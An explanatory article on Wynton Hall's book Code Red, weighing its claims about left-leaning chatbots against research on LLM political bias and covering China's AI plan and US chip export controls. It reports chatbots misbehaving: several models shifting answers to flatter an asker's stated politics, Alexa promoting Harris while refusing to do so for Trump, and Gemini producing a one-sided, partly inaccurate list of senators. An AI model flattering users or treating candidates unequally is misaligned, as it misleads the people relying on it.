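# Wynton Hall's "Code Red": political bias in AI and the race with China

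## Wynton Hall and the book "Code Red"

*Code Red: The Left, the Right, China, and the Race to Control AI* is a book about artificial intelligence and American politics by Wynton Hall, the social media director of the conservative news site Breitbart News. Broadside Books, an imprint of HarperCollins, published it on 17 March 2026. Hall addresses the book to conservatives and argues that AI is a form of political power, that the big technology companies and their chatbots lean left, and that the United States must "beat China without becoming China".

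### Hall's career

Hall is credited as sole author of *Code Red*, but he has spent much of his career writing for other people. He owns a ghostwriting and communications agency, Wynton Hall & Co., and ghostwrote several bestsellers, including Donald Trump's *Time to Get Tough* (2011). According to HarperCollins's author biography for *Code Red*, he has written or collaborated on twenty-seven books, for clients including "world leaders, tech moguls, and celebrities", and was a visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

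Hall has run Breitbart's social media for more than a decade and became its managing editor in 2013. He is also a distinguished fellow at the Government Accountability Institute (GAI), a conservative think tank that the writer Peter Schweizer and the political strategist Steve Bannon founded in 2012 with money from the family of the hedge fund manager Robert Mercer. GAI is best known for Schweizer's *Clinton Cash* (2015). It investigates mostly Democrats, and journalists and officials who followed up several of its most prominent allegations found no support for them. Bannon chaired Breitbart while he helped run GAI, and The Washington Post reported in 2016 that GAI had paid Hall $600,000 between 2012 and 2015, while he also worked for Breitbart. These ties matter to anyone reading about *Code Red* because most coverage of the book has come from Breitbart.

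### The argument

Hall gave an early version of the case in September 2025, in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist wing of the American right. He said tech elites believe that "code is upstream from culture". The line echoes a maxim of Andrew Breitbart, who founded Hall's employer, that politics is downstream from culture. Breitbart's maxim implies that whoever wins over films, schools and newspapers will win votes later. The line about code adds that the people who build software influence what everyone else reads and watches, and therefore how they vote. On this view, a movement that fights only over elections, or even only over culture, starts too late. Hall asked the audience what the conservative position on AI was.

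In a radio interview with Dan Proft, written up in Chicago's Morning Answer as *AI Race Is a Multifront War*, Hall called AI an "ideological jump ball" on which the right is badly undercoached. He said conservatives have trained instincts about taxes and abortion but no comparable instincts about AI. The title of his book, *Code Red*, refers both to an emergency and to his remedy, which, according to the publisher's description, is a "code" of principles drawn from the "red", or Republican, view of the world.

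Hall sums up his thesis by saying that AI is "not just a tool". In *What Do We Win If We Beat China in the AI Race?*, he told the podcaster A.J. Rice (2026) that AI is a tool but also "political and human power", the power to educate children or indoctrinate them, to create jobs or erase them, and to decide who comes home from a battlefield. He made the same argument to Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House, on Newt's World, in *The Race to Control AI*.

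This claim has a weak reading and a strong one, and the strong one needs evidence beyond what supports the weak one. On the weak reading, AI changes what governments, companies and individuals can do to one another, so the question of who controls it is political. Many people on the left would agree. On the strong reading, one side already holds the power and uses it deliberately. The publisher takes the strong reading in its description of the book, claiming that Big Tech is "quietly hard-coding left-wing ideology" into algorithms and that the left is "already weaponizing AI".

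The "code is upstream" argument also relies on the unsupported assumption that slanted chatbots change what people think. Even if every major chatbot leans left, its answers may not sway users, who have their own opinions and other sources of news. Researchers can measure how much a slanted answer changes users' views.

Hall's argument for urgency is based on elections. He told Rice to expect "massive pendulum swings" in AI policy depending on who holds office. He doesn't think the technology executives who attended Trump's second inauguration had changed their minds. Companies need federal approvals to build huge data centres, so they need to avoid a hostile White House, and Hall expects their friendliness to last about as long as that need. He told Chicago's Morning Answer that, with Republicans holding the presidency and both chambers of Congress, conservatives have what is likely to be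 their best chance for some time to shape AI policy. This argument holds even if chatbots aren't biased, as long as companies court whoever regulates them.

### What the book covers

*Code Red* is 320 pages long and, by Hall's count, took two years of research and has more than 800 endnotes. The publisher has advertised its topics but not its chapter titles, though Hall has described some of the contents in interviews. The first chapter covers political bias in AI systems, and he released a test of Google's Gemini chatbot alongside the book to make the same point. A later chapter covers containment, or how to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. Hall declined to rank the dangers when Chicago's Morning Answer asked him to. He calls these dangers a "multifront war", with fronts in schools, work, relationships, national security and religion.

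Hall is concerned about censorship through what he calls "scan-and-ban" technology. He told Chicago's Morning Answer that the process begins when an organisation such as the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation, gives a right-of-centre publisher a bad rating. Advertising networks then stop placing advertisements with the publisher, which loses income without any court or legislature having acted. AI matters here because software can scan far more text than human reviewers can. Hall also pointed to *Murthy v. Missouri*, the 2024 case about the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful, so Hall is right that it left the practice untouched. He is not a neutral witness, though, because Breitbart is a right-of-centre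 publisher that sells advertising.

The containment chapter is about what happens when expertise becomes easier to get. Hall sorts the effects of AI into "roses" and "landmines", and this change produces both. He told Rice that AI gives families who can't afford a tutor a low-cost one, but also gives terrorists PhD-level help with chemical or biological weapons. He also described cheap drones with facial recognition that could hunt down particular people. On Newt's World, he told Gingrich that mid-sized countries could also gain abilities that only large powers used to have.

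Hall is less enthusiastic about AI in war than his talk of a race might suggest. He told Rice that American forces used AI in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the strikes on Iran, and that it was valuable there for matching patterns across aerial footage, images from the ground and the faces of known targets. The same process can pick out a civilian or an American soldier by mistake, so he wants a human being "not just in the loop, but in command". A human in command decides what the machine is for and can overrule it, while a human in the loop might do no more than approve what it proposes.

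The chapters on private life cover AI companions, chatbots that act as a girlfriend, boyfriend or friend. Hall told Rice that they appeal to teenagers in particular because pandemic lockdowns cut many of them off from school dances and sports teams at the age when people learn to deal with rejection, and a companion never rejects anyone. He expects users to become more isolated, get used to constant flattery, and form unrealistic expectations of real partners. His explanation is plausible enough, but the cases he cited from the book are anecdotes, including one about a married man who said he loved his AI girlfriend more than his wife. They can't show how common such attachments are, or whether the chatbots caused the loneliness or attracted people who were already lonely.

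Hall advises parents that children should learn to use AI because, he told Rice, a worker who uses it will replace one who doesn't. But he says they should not rely on it so heavily that they stop thinking for themselves. The skill he values most is starting a business, including registering a company and running a payroll. *Code Red* also covers job losses, which Hall fears elites will use to make people dependent on the state, and religion, where its publisher holds out hope of a "spiritual renewal".

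Throughout this material, Hall uses "AI" for very different systems. The publisher of *Code Red* says that 99% of Americans use AI, mostly without realising it, and Hall explained to Rice that the technology is built into weather apps and satellite navigation. That is a fair use of the word, but these tools don't express political views. The 99% figure doesn't measure how many people ask chatbots political questions, and the book's claim about indoctrination depends on that much smaller group.

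### Sales and endorsements

*Code Red* entered the New York Times bestseller list at number 13 in its first week. Its endorsements came mainly from the right, including several from people close to Hall. Schweizer, who called it "one of the most important books in years", is president of the think tank where Hall is a fellow. Bannon, who also praised the book, co-founded that think tank and used to chair Breitbart. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, recommended it as a guide to using AI's "enormous potential" while making sure AI does not exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". The journalist Michael Shellenberger called the book an "illuminating, alarming exposé". The broadcasters Glenn Beck and Maria Bartiromo also praised it.

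The interviews have been friendly too. Rice told listeners that he had known Hall since 2012, when they were groomsmen at the same wedding, and that his public relations firm had helped promote the book. Kirkus, Publishers Weekly and the major newspapers do not appear to have reviewed it. The praise and sales are therefore good evidence that Hall reached his intended readers, but they do little to show whether he is right.

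### How a chatbot could come to lean left

Whether Hall is right about bias depends partly on how companies make chatbots. The program behind a chatbot is a large language model (LLM), a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its makers start with training data, which includes web pages, Wikipedia, books and academic papers, and cut it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text reads "the senator voted against the" and the next word is "bill". If the model gave "bill" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. If it gave a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. The program adjusts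 all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

That procedure does not mark sentences as true, fair or partisan. The model learns whatever patterns the text contains. If most pages that mention a politician are critical, the model is more likely to continue a mention of that politician with criticism. But developers choose the text, filtering out pages they consider low quality and often giving extra weight to sources they trust. Those choices can introduce a political tilt even when nobody had politics in mind.

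A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. In a common version, people write example answers for it to imitate, then raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. Under the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. Finally, developers adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher.

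This last step can magnify a small preference. If raters pick the more progressive of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the scores will differ by only about 0.2. But the training rewards that difference every time it comes up, so the finished model may give the progressive answer far more than 55% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which limits the effect. Fine-tuning can also reduce bias. A company that tells its raters to mark down partisan answers may end up with a more neutral model than the training data alone would have produced.

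After training, a company can still influence a model's answers by adding standing instructions to the start of every conversation. If the company lets the model search the web, the pages it finds will also affect its answers.

"Hard-coding" is therefore a misleading term. A programmer hard-codes a value by typing it into a program, and an LLM contains no line that states its opinion of the Republican Party. The closest equivalent is the standing instructions, where a company could write a political preference in plain English. The other routes are more diffuse, and a slant can come through them by design, through carelessness, or because the model picked it up from the internet. Testing a chatbot's answers may show that it leans, but Hall would need evidence from inside the company, such as the instructions given to raters or the reasons for choosing the data, to show that somebody intended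 it to.

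## The Gemini test and the claim that chatbots lean left

Hall released his test of Google's Gemini in March 2026, in the same week as *Code Red*. He used Gemini Pro with its deep research setting, in which the chatbot searches many web pages and writes a long report with sources. He asked it to assess whether the public statements of the 100 current US senators violated Gemini's hate speech policies. Gemini returned about 3,400 words that named seven Republicans and no Democrats.

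Fox News reviewed a screen recording of the prompt and the findings, so there is little reason to doubt that Gemini wrote the report. The report listed Marsha Blackburn for describing transgender identity as a harmful cultural "influence" and for using "woke" as a slur, and Tom Cotton for cosponsoring a bill to exclude transgender students from sports. Hall told Chicago's Morning Answer that its sources included Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch, the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD and the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks what it considers hate groups. The report also treated JD Vance and Marco Rubio as sitting senators, more than a year after they left to become vice president and secretary of state.

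Republican senators sided with Hall. Breitbart described Cotton as alarmed by the findings, and Blackburn called *Code Red* a "must-read". Google did not defend the list in its statement to Fox News, but said that Gemini is designed to offer a range of views, that no chatbot's answers are always perfect, and that surveys put Gemini among the least biased models.

### What one run can show

Republicans hold 53 of the 100 seats, so even a random draw would usually produce more Republicans than Democrats. But the chance of drawing seven Republicans in a row is only (53 × 52 × … × 47) / (100 × 99 × … × 94), or about 1%. It isn't clear whether Vance and Rubio were among the seven. In *Wynton Hall* (2026), on the Christian network TBN, Hall spoke of seven senators and then of Vance and Rubio as well. If they were two of the seven, only five were sitting senators, and the chance of drawing five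 Republicans in a row is about 4%.

The calculation makes luck a poor explanation, but it assumes each name was drawn independently. Gemini wrote one report from one set of web pages. A single page about opponents of transgender rights could have supplied several of the names, so the seven names are closer to one observation than to seven.

Something else skewed the list, and Hall's test can't show what, because several causes could produce the same seven names. The model may judge Republicans more harshly, or its sources may, since GLAAD and the SPLC both campaign against positions that many Republicans hold. The question may be loaded, because progressives make the charge of "hate speech" more often than conservatives do. Or Republican senators may have said more things that fit the definition.

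Bias in the model and bias in the sources are also hard to separate, because in deep research mode the model helps choose its sources. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, a 2025 paper, cites research in which LLMs rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. A model that rates outlets this way could select a slanted set of sources even if the material available on the web were balanced.

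In Ethics Alarms' *AI Partisan Bias, Pundit Partisan Bias*, a blogger who is himself hostile to the left put Hall's question to Gemini and got a refusal. Gemini answered that it has no hate speech policy like a social network's and that American law does not define the term. When he then asked which members of the Senate had engaged in hate speech, Gemini named three Republican senators, one of them, Markwayne Mullin, for nearly getting into a physical fight on the Senate floor. A fourth entry misidentified the Michigan state senator Winnie Brinks, a Democrat, as a Republican, and was about her reply to someone else's attack.

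The rerun used short chat answers, so it did not exactly repeat a deep research report. Even so, Hall's question produced a partisan list once and a refusal another time, and the tilt returned when the wording encouraged it. The blogger suspected bias but called the question a set-up. If Democrats make most of the accusations of hate speech, a chatbot summarising online material will mostly find accusations against Republicans.

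The reasons in Gemini's report are better evidence for Hall than the count. Cosponsoring a bill is not a public statement, and the rules of school sports are an ordinary subject for legislation. Treating Cotton's support for the bill as hate speech takes a side in a political dispute, wherever the judgement came from. Fox News made a weaker argument when it compared the list with inflammatory remarks by two Democrats, Dan Goldman and Jolanda Jones, because neither was a senator and so neither could have appeared on the list.

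### A better test

Google had suggested part of a better test four months earlier, in a different dispute with Blackburn. Gemma, a small Google model meant for developers, had generated false criminal allegations about her. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) reports that Google vice president Karan Bhatia told her such errors affected people across the political spectrum, and that she could check this by substituting another name. Blackburn called the reply a "desperate attempt to dodge accountability", but the suggested check was sound.

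To apply it to Hall's question, a researcher would collect real statements by senators of both parties and remove the names. With web search off, Gemini would judge each statement twice against the same written definition of hate speech, once with a Republican label and once with a Democratic one. The researcher would then count the statements whose verdict changed with the label. If the model ignores party, about half of those changes should go against each party. Suppose 20 verdicts change, and 17 of those statements are called hate speech only under the Republican label. A model that ignored party would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 0.3% of the time.

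The same materials can check the rival explanations:

- If Republican statements fail more often even without labels, the senators differ or the definition is slanted, and readers from both parties can inspect the flagged statements.
- If the list changes when the researcher turns search back on and restricts it to left-leaning and then right-leaning sites, the sources matter.
- If it changes when "hate speech" becomes a charge that conservatives make more often, such as contempt for religious believers, the question matters.

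Each version would need many runs, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Nobody seems to have done exactly this for the Senate, but Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) came close in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They put the names of politicians, companies and countries into controlled texts and measured how the models' output changed with the name, over 1.9 billion data points. The models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones. This is the best independent support for Hall's suspicion because it doesn't depend on what the politicians had said.

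### Why Hall thinks chatbots lean left

Hall's explanation starts with training data. He told TBN that chatbots learn from Wikipedia, which he considers far left, as well as Reddit, academic journals and Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. AI companies also buy archives from news publishers, and he said few of these are even in the political centre. In his example, a $50 million deal with a left-leaning newspaper would help the paper make payroll and put years of its reporting into the model.

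Hall also cites political donations by the people who build the systems. By his figures, 85% of donations from employees of Apple, Meta, Amazon and Google go to Democrats. He told TBN that people at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had given $200 million to Democratic causes since 2020, but he gave no breakdown.

Finally, Hall thinks people trust chatbots too much. A search engine offers a page of links, while a chatbot gives one confident answer. Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated system even when it is wrong "automation bias". A 3,400-word report with sources looks like the work of a careful researcher, and a reader who missed the mistake about Vance and Rubio would have little reason to question the rest.

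Hall's claim about training data has good support. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training data of open-source models and classified its politics. Every dataset skewed left. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' answers, and in most cases they did so before fine-tuning. This is what Hall's theory predicts, though the correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the answers.

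The donation figures are much weaker evidence, because they show how employees lean but not how those employees affect a model, and most employees of Apple or Amazon never work on one. Elon Musk's company xAI doesn't fit this part of the theory well. Musk wanted a chatbot free of left-wing bias, yet people in the Stanford survey described below saw more left-wing slant in xAI's models than in any other company's except OpenAI's. Shared training data explains that result better than staff politics does.

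*Code Red* opens with an example that is better designed than the Gemini test. Less than ten weeks before the 2024 election, users asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa why they should vote for Kamala Harris, and it gave them reasons. When they asked the same about Donald Trump, it refused to promote a candidate. Only the name had changed, so differences in sources or wording can't easily explain the result. Amazon called it an error and said it had fixed it. Voters got unequal treatment, though it may not have been deliberate. Harris had replaced Joe Biden only weeks before, and a filter written for the earlier candidates might not have covered her.

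### How strong the lean is

Hall told TBN's *Allen Jackson* (2026) that peer-reviewed research has reached a consensus that chatbots lean left. This is broadly true of mainstream models' default answers. In one of his sources, a 2023 study in the journal *Public Choice*, Fabio Motoki and colleagues gave ChatGPT a political questionnaire many times, first with no assigned role and then in the role of a Democrat or a Republican. Its default answers resembled the ones it gave as a Democrat.

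David Rozado's 2024 study of 24 conversational models placed most of them left of centre on a range of political tests. Rozado also tested a few models that had not yet been fine-tuned, and they scored near the centre. He treated this result as inconclusive because models at that stage often give incoherent answers to questionnaires, and incoherent answers average out near the middle. If the result held, it would contradict Hall by suggesting that the slant comes from fine-tuning and not from the data. Ceron and colleagues provide better evidence on the source of the slant because they compared models with the text used to train them.

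A more general problem with questionnaires is that few people ask chatbots to rate their agreement with a statement. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave two popular quizzes to seven chatbots. Most of those that answered leaned left, but Gemini consistently refused to answer. On one quiz, xAI's Grok had moved right since earlier testing, and on the other it came out as an "establishment liberal". Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tried 300 variations of one quiz on eight smaller models. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the instructions and the answer format all changed the scores significantly.

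What the chatbot infers about the asker can matter even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six leading models and varied only what the asker said about themselves. All six leaned left when given no such information, but moved to the right of centre when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. This doesn't fit well with Hall's picture of one ideology delivered to everybody. Many conservatives may instead get a chatbot that flatters them, which is a different problem.

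*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford study that used human raters instead of the quizzes. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (a political economist, not Wynton Hall) put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which raters could barely distinguish from neutral. Google's boast about surveys therefore had some basis. However, the study measured perception, and an accurate answer can look slanted to a reader who dislikes it.

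The companies' own numbers are more favorable. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, written from five political angles, and reported that GPT-5 models scored 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias. But that estimate covers all responses, including those to requests for recipes and code, so it doesn't measure how often political answers lean.

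Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. A model scores well if it gives both sides equally deep and helpful answers.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
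| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic used Claude as the grader, which is an obvious weakness, although checks with an OpenAI model gave broadly similar results and the company published its prompts so others could rerun the test. Neither company's test covers the kind of answer Hall got. Anthropic scored single replies to short prompts, and OpenAI excluded web search because separate systems find and select the sources. A model could help Republicans and Democrats equally well with their essays and still write a one-sided report if the web pages it used were slanted.

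Hall's first chapter is about what he calls the "hidden persuasion" of AI. The most relevant experiment on whether a chatbot's political lean can change votes is *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Yujin Potter and colleagues. They had 935 registered voters discuss the presidential candidates with a chatbot over five exchanges. Nobody had told the chatbots to persuade, but the Democrat's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This is a large effect for a short conversation, and it gives some support to Hall's worry. But the researchers arranged the discussions and measured the effect immediately afterward. Voters who rarely raise politics with a chatbot, or who tell it their party first, may not change their preference at all.

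### Hard-coded or inherited

When the host of *Allen Jackson* read out the publisher's line about "hard-coding" left-wing ideology, Hall answered that the bias is "baked in" and attributed it to training data. His claim is easier to defend than the publisher's because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the slant.

Researchers still disagree about how much fine-tuning contributes to bias. Elbouanani and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduces bias and that larger models show more of it. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven pairs of models before and after fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning introduces the bias, but it tested attitudes to countries, not parties. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that training larger models to be truthful can itself strengthen a left lean. If that holds up, developers could add to the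 slant unintentionally.

There are documented cases of deliberate intervention. In February 2024 Gemini drew America's founders as black and put nonwhite people in Nazi uniforms. *Anti-Religious "Effective Altruism" Behind AI's Persistent And Pervasive Left-Wing Bias*, from Michael Shellenberger's newsletter Public, attributes this to diversity wording that Google's system added to users' prompts. Shellenberger endorsed *Code Red*. Adding such wording is about as close to hard-coding as a chatbot gets, but Google does not seem to have wanted the results. A letter to the company on Senator Lummis's office website cites an internal memo that called many of Gemini's text answers from the period "completely unacceptable".

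The other clear case went in the opposite direction. According to Brookings, Grok told a user in July 2025 that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead.

The evidence therefore supports an inherited lean much better than a planned one. Hall could reasonably reply that a company bears some responsibility for a slant it never chose if it knows about the slant and leaves it in place when the remedy is easy. Companies have known about the lean for years, and the Stanford team found that simply telling many models to be neutral produced answers that users found less biased and trusted more. But that reply accuses companies of neglect, not of planning the lean, and OpenAI and Anthropic can point to work they have done to reduce bias.

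### Hall's remedies

Hall wants companies to disclose their training data. A good argument for this is that Ceron and colleagues could trace slant to its sources only because they studied models with open datasets. But disclosure alone wouldn't make a chatbot neutral. Truth Social's chatbot cited almost entirely conservative outlets when Brookings tested it, but still scored as liberal on the Political Compass quiz.

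He also wants the government to stop buying from vendors whose systems show political bias. He told Chicago's Morning Answer that a private company has every right to build a biased product, but that he objects because Google receives billions of dollars in federal contracts. His proposal would not regulate what chatbots may say to the public.

Much of it was federal policy before the book came out. President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025, around the time of a Washington summit on AI. *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025) described the summit as a victory lap for supporters of rapid AI development. According to Brookings, the order is meant to limit federal purchases to LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It also counts ideas such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism"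 as examples of ideological bias. An administration that lists only its opponents' ideas as bias has defined neutrality poorly, and a Democratic administration could rewrite the list.

Hall's proposal has the same difficulty, because someone must decide which vendors are biased. Gemini fails his test, ranks first on Anthropic's and refuses to answer the quizzes. An official could cite Hall's result to cancel Google's contracts or Anthropic's to keep them. Brookings found no shared industry standard, and without one a purchasing ban would depend heavily on who chose the test.

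He also wants schools to teach critical thinking, so that pupils check what chatbots tell them. That would help with mistakes like the one about Vance and Rubio, which pupils could look up in a minute. A one-sided choice of sources is harder to catch, because the reader has to know what the report left out.

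## China's 2017 plan and the case for winning the AI race

Hall wants Washington to pressure American AI companies over bias, but he also wants those companies to stay ahead of China's. He begins his account of the race in May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Hall calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims for world leadership by 2030. Hall also cites military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, and concludes that China seeks global military dominance.

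Hall told Chicago's Morning Answer that whoever dominates AI will also dominate the battlefield, from encryption and cybersecurity to missiles and infrastructure. One route he mentioned is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own code and the better version improves it again. He said China has had an explicit plan since 2017 to reach that dominance by 2030.

The Sputnik story fits the dates, since the State Council finished the plan on 8 July, about six weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, but it explains the causes less well. The defeat may have added urgency, but China already had an AI policy, and the plan mentions a three-year AI programme that the government had already issued. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) also describes a commercial boom, with advertisements on the Shanghai metro for English lessons taught by AI.

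### What the plan states about military aims

The full English text is available in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council set three targets:

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | More than 400 billion |
| 2030 | Become the world's "primary AI innovation center" | More than 1 trillion |

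Most of the document is about the economy and public services, including factories, farms, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly. The State Council also admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The plan has a short section on "military-civilian integration". In it, the State Council orders regular contact between universities, companies and military industry, and wants AI to support command decisions, "military deduction" (roughly, war-gaming) and defence equipment. It encourages civilian researchers to take on major defence projects, and wants new AI technology to reach the armed forces quickly and defence technology to be used in civilian products. Elsewhere in the plan, it lists national defence among the fields that AI should transform by 2030 and tells civilian and military users to share research platforms.

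Hall is therefore right that China's government planned to turn civilian AI to military use. But the 2017 plan does not set a goal of global military dominance, and the 2030 target he cites is for technology and industry. A government might leave such a goal out of a public document, so its absence doesn't prove that China's leaders lack it. In October 2017, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China should have "world-class" armed forces by the middle of the century. His stated goal was to match the strongest militaries, two decades later than Hall's date. Hall's claim would be easier to defend if he presented dominance as his own inference from China's conduct.

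The integration policy supports his practical advice even without the larger claim. If a Chinese internet company can be called on to help with defence research, American officials can't safely assume that chips sold to it will run only games and shopping apps.

### How close the race is

Hall supports his warning by saying that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are Chinese. That is roughly the share who come from China, but fewer work there. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47% of the top tier had taken their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, while 42% worked in the United States. So many of the researchers in Hall's figure were working in the United States.

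Hall also says that China produces twice as many PhDs relevant to AI as the United States. This resembles a 2021 forecast by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that China would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics by 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. Those totals cover many fields with little connection to AI. The American total also includes foreign students, many of them Chinese, so the benefit to the United States depends partly on how many stay.

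Hall also says that China awarded six times as many bachelor's degrees in science and engineering as the United States in 2022. China has a little over four times as many people, so it awarded about 1.4 times as many degrees per person. The total still matters for staffing laboratories and factories, but it is weak evidence of which country builds the best models.

A direct comparison of the two countries' models would be more useful. In *The Code War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the US Air Force officer Emanuel Prodan says the United States and China are in a "dead heat", but cites no tests of their models.

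If the race is that close, winning it may not bring the dominance Hall expects, because the country in second place could catch up within months unless the leader very quickly gained a lasting advantage. Recursive self-improvement might provide that advantage, because the leader's gains would compound, and much of Hall's case for treating the race as decisive depends on it.

### Which chips China can buy

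Hall's main policy is to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China. He told Chicago's Morning Answer that both parties broadly agree on blocking Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin series, and that doing so is essential to the American lead. Congress may soon write part of his position into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to use the annual defence bill to ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months.

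The H200 is the harder case because it is one generation older than Blackwell but still powerful enough to train advanced models. The host cited a warning from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, that selling H200s to China would raise the price of laptops and phones and help China overtake the United States. Hall replied that consumer devices don't contain the H200. He then defended controls on "the most sensitive chips" without saying whether the H200 should count as one.

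His correction doesn't refute Warren's point about prices, because a chip can make laptops more expensive without being inside one if it competes with laptop parts for factory capacity or memory. The Trump administration addressed the supply problem in its export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, describes the rule in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). A seller must show that exports will not reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

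BIS made the rule in January 2026, two months before *Code Red* came out. Until then, officials refused licences by default. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now review applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case. The pending ban on Blackwell-class chips would not change this policy.

Officials approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send to China under it, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the licensing records, as the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced on 19 November. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's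 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added to the list only after they had their licences.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived, largely because Beijing has held back approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China's government, which wants its companies to rely less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The administration had argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology "ecosystem". China's reluctance to buy the chips weakens that argument because it makes China less likely to depend on them.

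A ban on shipments also doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Networked data centres count together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites. BIS also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,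 Brazil and Thailand because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on.

### Data and data centres

Hall calls TikTok and DeepSeek "data vacuums". TikTok is the video app that the Chinese company ByteDance created, and DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company with a popular chatbot. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company that holds Americans' data might have to hand it over.

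This danger clearly applies to DeepSeek's own app, because the company stores users' data in China. But DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An American university that runs one on its own computers need not send DeepSeek anything, though the model could still have other faults, such as censoring answers about Chinese politics. TikTok's position changed in January 2026, when a mostly American-owned joint venture took responsibility for its US data. Hall's label therefore fits the DeepSeek app better than it fits DeepSeek's downloadable models or today's TikTok.

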